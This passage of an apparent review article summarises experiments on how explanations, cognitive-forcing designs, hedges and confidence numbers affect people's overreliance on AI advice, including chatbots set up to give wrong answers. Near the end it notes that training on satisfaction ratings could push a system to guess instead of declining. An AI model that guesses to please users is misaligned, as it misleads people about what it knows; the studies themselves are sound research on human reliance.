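These agents seem to have become better at deciding which flats to leave to the AI, but not at pricing flats themselves. The researchers checked this by making agents decide whether to leave one flat to the AI before seeing any details of it. When agents chose to price that flat themselves, their errors were about the same with and without explanations. If the charts had taught them to price flats, their errors should have been smaller with explanations.

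Because the agents were so overconfident at the start, almost anything that made them less confident would have improved their calibration. A second experiment, on whether borrowers had repaid loans, gives better evidence because it also measured resolution. Its final sample was 152 people working in finance and insurance. Explanations lowered their confidence from 67.5% to 61.0% on loans that people in an earlier test had often misjudged, and from 69.8% to 66.2% on loans that people in that test had usually judged correctly.

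The gap in confidence between easier and harder loans widened from 2.3 to 5.2 points. This was an improvement in resolution, but the gap was still small given that people in the earlier test had judged 80.5% of the easier loans and 46.2% of the harder ones correctly. Accuracy after delegation rose from 63.2% to 66.0% (p = .042).

The researchers suggest that people lose confidence when they learn that the AI weighs the facts differently from them. Confidence fell mainly among participants who said the AI's approach was not especially similar to their own. But participants rated similarity after seeing the explanations, and the researchers did not assign them to agree or disagree with the AI, so people who were already unsure of their method may have given lower similarity ratings.

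These results differ from those for Theta and the visual puzzles, where explanations made people more confident. Those explanations came with an answer to the question at hand, whereas the estate agents and finance workers learned how the system worked in general and then had to judge their own ability without being given an answer. The experiments show that learning about an AI's method can make people more realistic about their own ability, but not that people examine an answer more carefully when it comes with reasons.

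### Thinking inferred from a statistical model

Some researchers infer deliberation from questionnaires instead of observing it. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's and could then change theirs. About half also saw how features of the car had influenced the AI's estimate. The researchers had tampered with some of the AI's input data so that the AI was right only half the time.

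Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed, and how responsible it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation model, which estimates how much of an effect passes through intermediate steps. In the model, explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and this perceived transparency was linked in two opposite ways to switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

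The direct link between perceived transparency and being misled was negative (−0.26). Matschak and colleagues had predicted this because they expected transparency to help people evaluate advice critically. The indirect links were positive (0.43 in total). People who found the AI more transparent also tended to trust its competence more and hold it more responsible, and people with those views were misled more often. The researchers interpret this as people relying on cues instead of evaluating the advice carefully.

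This is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups, because the researchers randomised only the explanations. Seeing explanations correlated only weakly with switching to right answers (0.039) and to wrong ones (0.105). Neither correlation was statistically significant, which would take about 0.14 with 200 people. The reported averages and spreads imply that, over the 12 cars, people with explanations made about 0.3 more switches to wrong answers and 0.1 more to right ones than people without them.

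The rest of the model depends on associations between people's ratings and their choices, which could have other causes. Participants gave the ratings after the task, so someone who had often followed the AI may have decided in hindsight that it must be competent. A generally trusting person might also rate the AI highly and follow it without either causing the other.

The apparent benefit of transparency needs particular caution. Before any adjustment, people who found the AI more transparent made slightly more harmful switches (a correlation of 0.139). The link becomes negative only after adjusting for how much people trusted the AI and how responsible they held it. The three ratings have correlations of 0.63 to 0.77 with each other, so the adjusted result depends on the fairly unusual people who found the AI transparent but did not trust it much. These people may read more critically,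 or they may just be more sceptical.

Matschak and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure intuitive or deliberate thinking directly, and recommend tracking eye or mouse movements in future work. Their model is a reasonable hypothesis about how explanations could mislead people. But they would probably have seen a similar pattern if explanations had not changed how people thought and trusting participants had simply followed the AI more.

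### Tempting answers and "I don't know"

Two sets of experiments from 2026 compare people with and without access to an AI, using tasks in which a lack of reflection should be visible in the answer.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The right answer is five cents. Someone who gets it right has probably stopped to check, unless they already knew the puzzle.

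Across three experiments, 1,372 people each tried seven problems that had a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the wrong one, chosen at random. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. They were also more confident overall (77.0%, against 65.3%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

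When participants in the first experiment consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Across all three experiments, they did so 73.2% of the time. Both percentages exclude problems where people never opened the chat. In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the problems it would answer incorrectly, so they followed wrong advice on about 42% of all such problems.

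Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But the rate at which people followed wrong advice overstates how often the chatbot changed an answer, because the chatbot offered a common mistake that many of them would have made alone. The fall in accuracy of about 14 points is a better measure of the harm. Even people whose answers the chatbot changed may have read its argument, tried to check it and found it convincing.

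The third experiment gives better evidence that people had not been checking as well as they could. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants, and followed its right advice slightly more often. General distrust does not explain this result, because it would have made them reject more of the right advice too. The design cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

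Shaw and Nave also measured need for cognition, a questionnaire score for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Across the three experiments, people with higher scores were less likely to follow wrong advice and more likely to reject it and find the right answer. This fits the idea that following wrong advice partly reflects a lack of effort, although people who enjoy thinking may also be better at these puzzles.

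Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let people decline to answer. In five experiments, 3,132 participants tried six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the last three experiments, participants in some groups gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

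| Experiment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Paid, no AI | Paid, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In the first four experiments, people could choose whether to ask the AI. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and the results were similar. Without payments, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence, access to the AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale.

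Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people lower their standard for answering when a fluent reply is available. They say this cannot be sensible reliance on a good tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants presumably did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile for anyone who thinks they are more than 50% likely to be right, and paid participants with the AI were 73.5% confident on average. Given what they believed, it made sense for most of them to answer. They may have trusted the AI too much on this kind of question, which is a different mistake from failing to consider whether they knew enough.

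The measure also doesn't distinguish participants who didn't try from those who thought hard and said they didn't know, because Marcoccia and colleagues counted blank responses and random typing as "I don't know". In experiment 2, people without the AI said "I don't know" about half as often as in the other experiments. The researchers suspected that asking for confidence ratings had encouraged them to guess.

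Neither set of experiments isolates the effect of an explanation. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave a short rationale with every answer, right or wrong, and no group saw the answers alone. Marcoccia and colleagues told their model to answer briefly and varied whether people had access to its answers, not whether those answers came with reasons. It would be easy to add to either design a comparison between one group that sees only the chatbot's wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem, that the ball costs ten cents, and another that sees the same answer with an argument for it. If the argument helps people think, more of the second group should notice that the prices don't add up.

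## Experiments that prompt people to think before accepting an answer

People who can accept an AI system's answer with one click may never examine the explanation beside it. Some researchers have therefore changed the interface so that accepting the answer takes more thought, without changing the explanation. They call this cognitive forcing, a term from medicine, where it refers to techniques such as using a checklist or pausing briefly before settling on a diagnosis.

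*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. In the study, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was correct for 75% of the meals. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and gave carbohydrate and flavour figures for its four best replacements. Whenever the AI was wrong, its list left out the main source of carbohydrates, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could see that an ingredient was missing.

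The researchers tried three forcing designs. One hid the AI's advice until the participant clicked a button to see it. Another asked for the participant's own answer first. The third imposed a 30-second wait, during which a message said that the AI was processing the image. Two ordinary designs showed the advice and explanation immediately, and one of these added the AI's confidence when it was unsure. These are the pooled results for finding the ingredient to replace:

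| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

Prompting people to think before accepting the AI's answer reduced overreliance by 16 points (p = .003), but on meals where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people with no AI. Accuracy across all meals hardly changed.

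People must therefore have done worse when the AI was right. With ordinary designs, accuracy was 56% overall and 8% on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, which implies about 72% on the rest. The same calculation gives about 67% with forcing. Acceptance of right answers fell by roughly five points, which could be chance, while acceptance of wrong ones fell by 16. The gap between the two acceptance rates grew from about 8 points to 19, so people were not simply rejecting more answers regardless of whether they were right.

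The results were less favourable on the full task, which also required people to choose the best replacement. By the same calculation, forcing lowered acceptance of both right and wrong suggestions by four or five points. When the AI was wrong, people found the best replacement more often with forcing, but still only 9% of the time, compared with 3% without it. Choosing a replacement meant weighing flavour against carbohydrates, which is harder to do from a photograph.

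The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, although they may work in different ways. For example, someone who never clicks the button to see the advice can't be misled by it. Everyone who received advice could also see an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the explanations contributed anything. A 30-second wait before an answer with no explanation might have worked just as well.

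### Who benefited and who objected

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, though the dislike was mild on average. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system often were small and not significant. Correlations provide stronger evidence, since people who liked or trusted a design less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. They may have disliked the extra effort, or they may have noticed the AI's mistakes, which would be a good reason to trust it less.

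The researchers also split participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of complete, correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people with high scores. Among those with low scores, the rise from 3% to about 6% was not significant. The researchers therefore conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think.

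The two groups improved almost equally on the first step, finding the carbohydrates. High scorers went from 8% to 29% correct and low scorers from 9% to 26%, and both changes were significant. An effect may be significant in one group and not in another even if it is the same size in both, so the evidence that high scorers benefited more is suggestive at best. High scorers were also the ones who trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones.

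### Explanations without an answer

If prompting people to think makes them study the AI's reasons, they should learn something from those reasons. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) measured this learning to test whether people deliberated. Participants, most of them unpaid volunteers, saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more of a particular nutrient. Each set of three questions depended on one nutritional fact, such as avocados being high in fat. People answered the first question unaided, the second with help and the third unaided again. The difference between their first and third answers shows how much they learned.

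The researchers scored improvement as a share of what was possible, so someone who goes from 50% correct to 75% scores 0.5. In each of three experiments, they compared questions that came with one kind of AI help to questions on which people learned only whether they had been right.

| Help from the AI | Improvement while helped | Improvement afterwards | Improvement afterwards without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
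| Answer and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Same, after people gave their own answer | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved people's choices at the time. Only explanations without an answer led to more learning than the comparison questions (p < .001), and a second sample gave the same result. A participant who read that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates still had to work out which plate to choose. The results suggest that many people who also saw the answer skipped this step.

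Asking people to answer first did not help them learn more, even though this design had reduced overreliance in the 2021 experiment. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who commit to an answer may reflect more on what they already know, and then accept or reject the AI's answer without absorbing its reasons. If so, a forcing design can reduce overreliance without making the explanation more useful.

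The AI in these experiments was always right, though participants were told to expect occasional mistakes, so the results don't show how well people can tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones. Withholding the answer might not protect people from a false explanation, because someone who believes that avocados contain little fat will draw the wrong conclusion unaided. The comparison between the three kinds of help is also flawed. When the explanation appeared alone, green arrows on the screen pointed to it, which may have drawn more attention to the text. In the other two experiments, the arrows pointed to the answer.

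People high in need for cognition learned more from the explanations alone than people low in it (0.39 against 0.26, p = .02). The two groups learned about equally when the explanation came as feedback after they had answered, so the gap seems to depend on having to work out the answer from the explanation.

### Questions and partial explanations

An AI system can also leave some of the reasoning to the reader by phrasing its explanation as a question. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had about 200 people judge whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically sound. Some received an ordinary explanation of why the reasoning held or failed, while others received the same information as a question. For instance, a system can ask whether one person's bad experience proves anything about a whole group, instead of telling the reader that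 it doesn't.

People who saw questions recognised logically flawed statements better than people who saw explanations or had no help. The gain over explanations is notable because the AI was always right, so anyone who accepted its explanations would have scored perfectly. But a question such as "Does it follow?" may hint that the answer is no, and people who became more suspicious of every argument would also catch more of the flawed ones. The questions improved discrimination only if people also kept accepting sound arguments. The results do not show what happens when a system asks a misleading question.

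In 2025, Sander de Jong and three colleagues tested partial explanations, which give some of the reasoning and leave the reader to supply the rest. In one experiment, 264 people looked for shortest paths, and in another, 210 people corrected text. Participants saw the AI's suggestion with no explanation, a full one or a partial one. The partial explanations, which served as a forcing design, reduced overreliance.

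The effect depended on task difficulty. According to de Jong's (2026) summary in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, people engaged with the forcing design when they felt able to reason through the problem themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. Need for cognition made a similar difference to that in the meal experiment.

This fits the cost-benefit account by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Completing a half-finished argument is worth trying only if people expect to succeed. Partial explanations should therefore help people tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones on problems they can manage, but do little on the hardest problems, where people are least able to catch a mistake on their own. Whether people try also depends on how capable they feel, which often differs from how capable they are.

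A design that makes people think may still direct their attention to only one option. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that existing forcing designs explain only the machine's decision. A participant who thinks about the meal for 30 seconds and then studies the AI's reasons for replacing the beans has received no evidence about the rice. Showing arguments for and against an answer, as described earlier, partly addresses this objection.

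Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked participants in an investment task to explain their reasoning to an AI, which then built on that reasoning in its comments. Compared with an AI that made recommendations, this AI fitted better into people's thinking and led to slightly better decisions, but it took more effort to use and gave people fewer new ideas. A system that starts from the user's reasons is less likely to raise something the user has missed.

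### Warnings, highlights and withheld answers

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three interventions on advice from GPT-4o. Their 400 participants each answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone, then saw the AI's advice and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy at both stages. The researchers arranged for half of the LSAT advice to be wrong.

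One group saw ordinary advice, consisting of an answer and an explanation. A second group saw advice that ended with a disclaimer that readers should verify the information. A third saw red or pink highlighting on words the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth saw an argument that supported the answer without stating it, or a calculation with the last step missing.

The following rates cover only the LSAT questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's:

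| Form of advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 21 |

Highlighting mostly made people switch less, whether the advice was right or wrong. It lowered switching to wrong advice by 18 points and to right advice by 14, although only the first change was significant. Withholding the answer was more selective, lowering switching to wrong advice by 19 points and to right advice by 8. The disclaimer did best, since people followed wrong advice less often and right advice slightly more often. It was the only intervention that significantly improved the ratio between the two rates (p = .04).

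The disclaimer was the same sentence for every question, so it could not tell readers which answers were wrong. If it helped, it must have done so by prompting them to use evidence they already had. The result is encouraging for such a simple intervention, but it rests on two LSAT questions and one p-value among many comparisons. The interventions did not significantly change overall accuracy, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the jars.

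The jar experiment also showed the main danger of withholding answers, which is that people make less use of good advice. Advice counted as good if it was closer to the truth than the person's first estimate. With ordinary advice, people moved at least slightly towards good advice 91% of the time and towards bad advice 85% of the time. When they had to finish the calculation themselves, these rates fell to 67% and 57%. Counting only moves of more than halfway to the AI's figure, they followed good and bad advice equally often (45%). Bo and colleagues suggest that many people kept their own estimate because they thought the calculation was not worth the trouble.

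When the last step was missing, people spent nearly twice as long on the jar advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first answer. Highlighting also slowed them down, while the disclaimer added little time. More time did not bring better judgement, since the disclaimer produced the clearest improvement.

Across all the groups, people's confidence on the LSAT questions rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the AI than after a right one (p = .02). The disclaimer group was again an exception, because there confidence rose less when people followed wrong advice than when they followed right advice. All three interventions made the advice seem less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate. A word can have a low probability because another word would have worked just as well, so some highlights may have led people to doubt sound advice.

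These comparisons probably understate the effect forcing can have, because everyone, including the group given ordinary advice, had already answered alone. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding a second prompt to think.

### When the extra effort pays

Forcing designs trade errors of one kind for errors of another, and the balance depends on how often the AI is right. Let *p* be that share, *g* the gain in correct answers when the AI is wrong, and *d* the drop in correct answers when it is right. The change in overall accuracy is:

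(1 − *p*)*g* − *pd*

In the 2021 meal experiment, *g* was 19 points for finding the ingredient and *d* was about 5. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, accuracy should rise by one point, and it did. The break-even point is an AI accuracy of about 79%. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, forcing would lower their accuracy by 2.6 points.

Even at 90%, forcing would reduce total harm if accepting a wrong answer were more than about 2.4 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. These figures are rough because *d* is small and uncertain.

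The calculation leaves out time. A 30-second wait on each of 100 cases adds 50 minutes to a working day. De Jong argues that organisations which reward speed will find the delay hard to justify, especially if a competitor sells the same advice without it. Experts who can already evaluate the advice may find the prompts tedious. People who see the same prompt repeatedly may learn to click through it, as they do with security warnings. Nearly all the evidence comes from single sessions, which are too short to show whether this happens.

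Learning is a stronger reason to make people think before accepting an answer in training than in routine work. A trainee who works out the answer from an explanation may become better at the job, which could make up for the lost time. But de Jong raises the possibility that people come to depend on the prompts and stop reflecting without them.

Buçinca and colleagues propose using strong forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the final decision. This would save time and preserve the benefit of good advice in the other cases. But to choose those few cases, a system has to predict both when its answer may be wrong and whether the user could do better.

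## Explanations of hedged or uncertain answers

A system that can predict when its answer may be wrong can warn the reader. It might hedge in words ("I'm not sure, but it seems that..."), show a confidence number such as 60%, or explain why it is uncertain, for instance because two sources disagree. Unlike an explanation of the answer, which gives reasons to believe it, an explanation of the uncertainty shows the reader what might be wrong with it. A chatbot might also open with "I'm not sure" and then give three confident paragraphs in favour of the answer, which could undo the warning.

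How much a warning helps depends on where it appears. Suppose a reader cannot check anything and goes only by the hedge, accepting a share *u* of the system's unhedged answers and a smaller share *h* of its hedged ones. Let *m* be the share of wrong answers that carry a hedge and *n* the share of right answers that do. The reader's discrimination is then:

*R* − *W* = (*u* − *h*)(*m* − *n*)

For example, a system might give 82 right answers and 18 wrong ones, and hedge ten of each, so *m* is 56% and *n* is 12%. A reader who accepts 90% of the unhedged answers and 60% of the hedged ones has a discrimination of 13 points. If persuasive reasons raise acceptance of the hedged answers to 75%, discrimination falls by half, to 6.5 points. If the system hedges right and wrong answers equally often, the hedges cannot help this reader.

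### Hedges in words

Before the experiment with Theta, some of the same researchers studied hedged answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources, including the web. One group worked without an AI. The other three saw answers attributed to "AI system A", a fictional search engine. The researchers had taken these answers, with their supporting text and links, from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half were wrong.

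One group saw these answers unhedged. For the other two groups, the researchers rewrote the opening words of half the answers. "Yes" became something like "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" for one group and "It's not clear, but it seems like" for the other. Nothing else in the answers changed, so the experiment measured only the effect of hedging answers that already had supporting text.

| | No AI | Unhedged answers | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges |
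|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Accuracy | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 40.1% | 47.8% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.66 |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.22 | 4.30 | 4.27 | 4.34 |
| Minutes per question | 1.57 | 2.13 | 2.03 | 2.10 |
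| Reported searching the web | 92.9% | 19.1% | 23.2% | 27.0% |

The figures are estimates from separate statistical models, so overall accuracy is not an exact average of the two rows below it. People in the group without AI never saw the AI's answers, so their agreement rate is how often they reached the same answer on their own.

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI by about six points and raised accuracy by nine, and both changes were statistically significant. People accepted 52% of wrong answers, down from 67%, but accepted right answers about as often. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw first-person hedges still did much worse than people who had no AI.

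The improvement is surprising because the researchers chose at random which answers to hedge. That made *m* and *n* equal on average, so participants who relied only on the hedges would not have improved. Those who improved must have used other evidence, such as their own knowledge, the linked sources or the web.

It is less clear whether the hedges made people look for more information. The three groups with AI did not differ significantly in how long they took or how often they opened links or searched the web. Within groups, however, there were differences between hedged and unhedged answers. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the unhedged ones. They also said less often that they had based their final answer on the AI's when it was hedged (57.4% against 73.2%). Both differences were significant. In the impersonal group,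 people spent significantly longer on questions with hedged answers (2.23 minutes against 1.84), but the increase in searching was not significant.

In written comments, 13 participants said the AI's uncertainty made them search, and 11 said it made them check the links. Another 10 said they disagreed with the AI because it was uncertain.

Impersonal hedges may have mostly made people defer less to the AI. Compared with unhedged answers in the same group, they raised people's accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right. First-person hedges raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it by only three or four percentage points when the AI was right. These comparisons were exploratory.

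First-person hedges may also have affected how people treated unhedged answers. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people who had seen first-person hedges on other answers were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. An occasional "I'm not sure" might remind people that the system makes mistakes. It could instead make unhedged answers seem safe. One participant reported assuming that the AI was usually correct when it seemed confident.

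People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system in future (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 with unhedged answers), while impersonal hedges did not have this effect. Companies that want to keep their users therefore have a reason to avoid first-person hedges, even though these worked best. The benefit might also be smaller among ordinary users, because Kim and colleagues excluded 252 of 656 completed responses under preset quality rules, and the remaining participants were probably more careful than average.

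### Confidence numbers

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early experiment comparing confidence numbers with explanations. In it, 72 online workers predicted from census records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers were right 65% of the time before seeing any advice, and the AI 75% of the time. Half of the workers saw the AI's confidence in each case, stated as how often it was right about similar people, such as "correct 8 times out of 10". Unlike the random hedges in the medical experiment, these numbers closely matched the AI's actual accuracy.

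When people saw the AI's confidence scores, they relied on it more if its confidence was above 80%, but not if it was lower. Without the scores, they relied on it about equally at every level of confidence. The pattern was the same when relying on the AI meant handing over a case without seeing its answer.

However, final accuracy did not improve. Cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, and people were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. If an AI is right on 55% of hard cases and a person is right on 50%, the person is correct to doubt the AI but will still do worse by overruling it. On easier cases, people and the AI mostly agreed already, so extra trust could improve accuracy little.

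In a second experiment, nine people saw a bar chart of how much each fact had counted towards the AI's answer, instead of a confidence number. When the AI is unsure, the bars for and against its answer nearly balance, so the chart can show uncertainty indirectly. Participants did not seem to use it this way. They switched to the AI's answer about as often at every level of AI confidence, much like people who saw the answer alone, and they were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues compared groups of only nine people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but it does not support the idea that people can read uncertainty from an explanation of the answer.

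More detailed signals did not significantly improve accuracy either. Cohen and colleagues showed a probability for each option, and Bo and colleagues highlighted uncertain words.

People may also misunderstand what a confidence number means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer matched its source. Several switched between these meanings during the interview. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified its answer, which would make checking it seem pointless.

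The researchers then showed each of 5,151 people one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medication. Most of the screenshots also signalled high or low confidence, using a label, a percentage or a sentence. People rated answers marked with high confidence as slightly more accurate than those marked with low confidence (3.77 against 3.62 on a five-point scale), a gap about as large as the one between their ratings of right and wrong answers. Participants rated the answers but did not have to act on them, so the experiment does not show how much such signals change how far people rely on the answers.

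### Hedges with reasons attached

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied both the hedge and the explanation. In their main experiment, 179 people read language models' answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Each reply began with a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Replies without an explanation were about nine words long, the short explanations typically 24 to 34, and the long ones 64 to 115.

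The reply's wording strongly affected people's confidence, which was lower for "somewhat sure" than for "sure", and lowest for "not sure". Including a short explanation raised their confidence, and a long one raised it further.

Long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the researchers' analysis favoured no real difference. In a separate experiment, people who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, while the models' internal probabilities scored around 0.75 to 0.78. The internal probabilities thus contained useful information about the models' mistakes that the explanations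 did not convey.

The comparison between long and short replies averages over all three levels of certainty, so it does not show whether adding reasons made the words "not sure" less effective. The hedged explanations also differed in content from the confident ones. For example, one question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, and the correct answer was their velocity. When told to sound sure, GPT-3.5 explained that the carts would move together. When told to sound unsure, it suggested that they might move in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together, but then concluded that they would have the same velocity. If the second version makes readers less confident, the faulty reasoning may be part of the cause, along with the hedge.

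The researchers also simulated a system whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the judgements in which the two happened to match, such as "not sure" with low confidence or "sure" with high confidence. In the formula, this makes *m* larger than *n*. People's estimates were better calibrated than with ordinary explanations, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately.

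The answers people chose did not become more accurate, for much the same reason as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A good hedge can help people recognize that an answer is doubtful, but they need some knowledge or a source to find a better one.

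Developers also cannot assume that a model will choose hedges that match the probability it is describing, even when that probability is reliable. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well language models put numerical likelihoods and uncertainty into words. The models were generally consistent, but their wording was poorly calibrated, especially for uncertainty.

### Explaining why the answer is uncertain

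If a hedge leaves people doubtful without telling them what to check, explaining the doubt might help. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Show me the evidence* with 208 people, who each assessed eight factual claims. An AI system judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of its verdicts were wrong, and half had a certainty below 50%. Participants could click to open two pieces of evidence, then chose either to use the verdict or to "do more research".

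All participants saw the certainty percentage, but the text shown with it varied. One group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and its certainty. A second saw reasons for the verdict. A third saw an explanation of the uncertainty, which listed passages that agreed or conflicted and described how they affected the system's certainty.

| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
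|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Used the verdict when certainty was high | 64.5% | 65.6% | 57.9% |
| Used the verdict when certainty was low | 43.8% | 50.0% | 45.7% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Rated usefulness of the explanation (1–7) | 4.70 | 5.12 | 4.98 |

Explaining the uncertainty did not measurably help. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they used the verdicts (p = .164), and neither the verdicts' correctness nor their certainty changed this. Discrimination was 37 points with no explanation, 37 with the verdict explained and 39 with the uncertainty explained. Participants rated explanations of the verdict as significantly more useful than the bare restatement, but the difference was not significant for explanations of the uncertainty.

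Both kinds of explanation made people less likely to open all the evidence. As with the nurses and the shift plan, this could mean that people checked less or that they searched more efficiently, but here the researchers reported results for wrong verdicts separately. The share of wrong verdicts that people used was four percentage points higher when the verdict was explained and three points lower when the uncertainty was explained. Either difference could be due to chance, so there is no clear sign that people checked less carefully. The explanations quoted the evidence, so many people may have needed to open only one document. Even so, 64% of all participants opened both documents for every claim. This is far higher than the share of people who typically follow links, probably because the text appeared on the same page.

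The quality of the explanations may have limited their value. For the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build, the system gave the verdict "False" with 31% certainty. Taken literally, this means the claim is more likely true than false. Part of the explanation was that "expended to" in the evidence matched "invested in building" in the claim, from which a reader learns almost nothing about windmills. Some participants found such explanations confusing. It might have been more helpful to explain that the claim came from a misquotation, and that the original said only badly placed windmills may never generate that much energy.

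Participants could also choose "do more research" without having to do any, so being cautious took little effort. People who must give an answer might use more of the doubtful verdicts. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints the paper as a chapter, so the two publications describe one experiment.

A system can also decline to answer and explain why. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions with a system's responses. Some answers were true and some were false, and in most groups the system refused to answer some questions. Some of the people who saw refusals were also told the reason, which was either that the system had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted. When the system refused two questions, giving a reason raised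 satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused four, the increase was small and not significant.

Refusals did not make people think the system's other answers were more accurate, whether or not the system gave reasons for them. The reasons made an occasional refusal more acceptable, but Nahar and colleagues found no sign that they helped people decide which of the remaining answers to believe. People were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. A developer who trains a system on satisfaction ratings could therefore encourage it to guess.

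### Differences between readers

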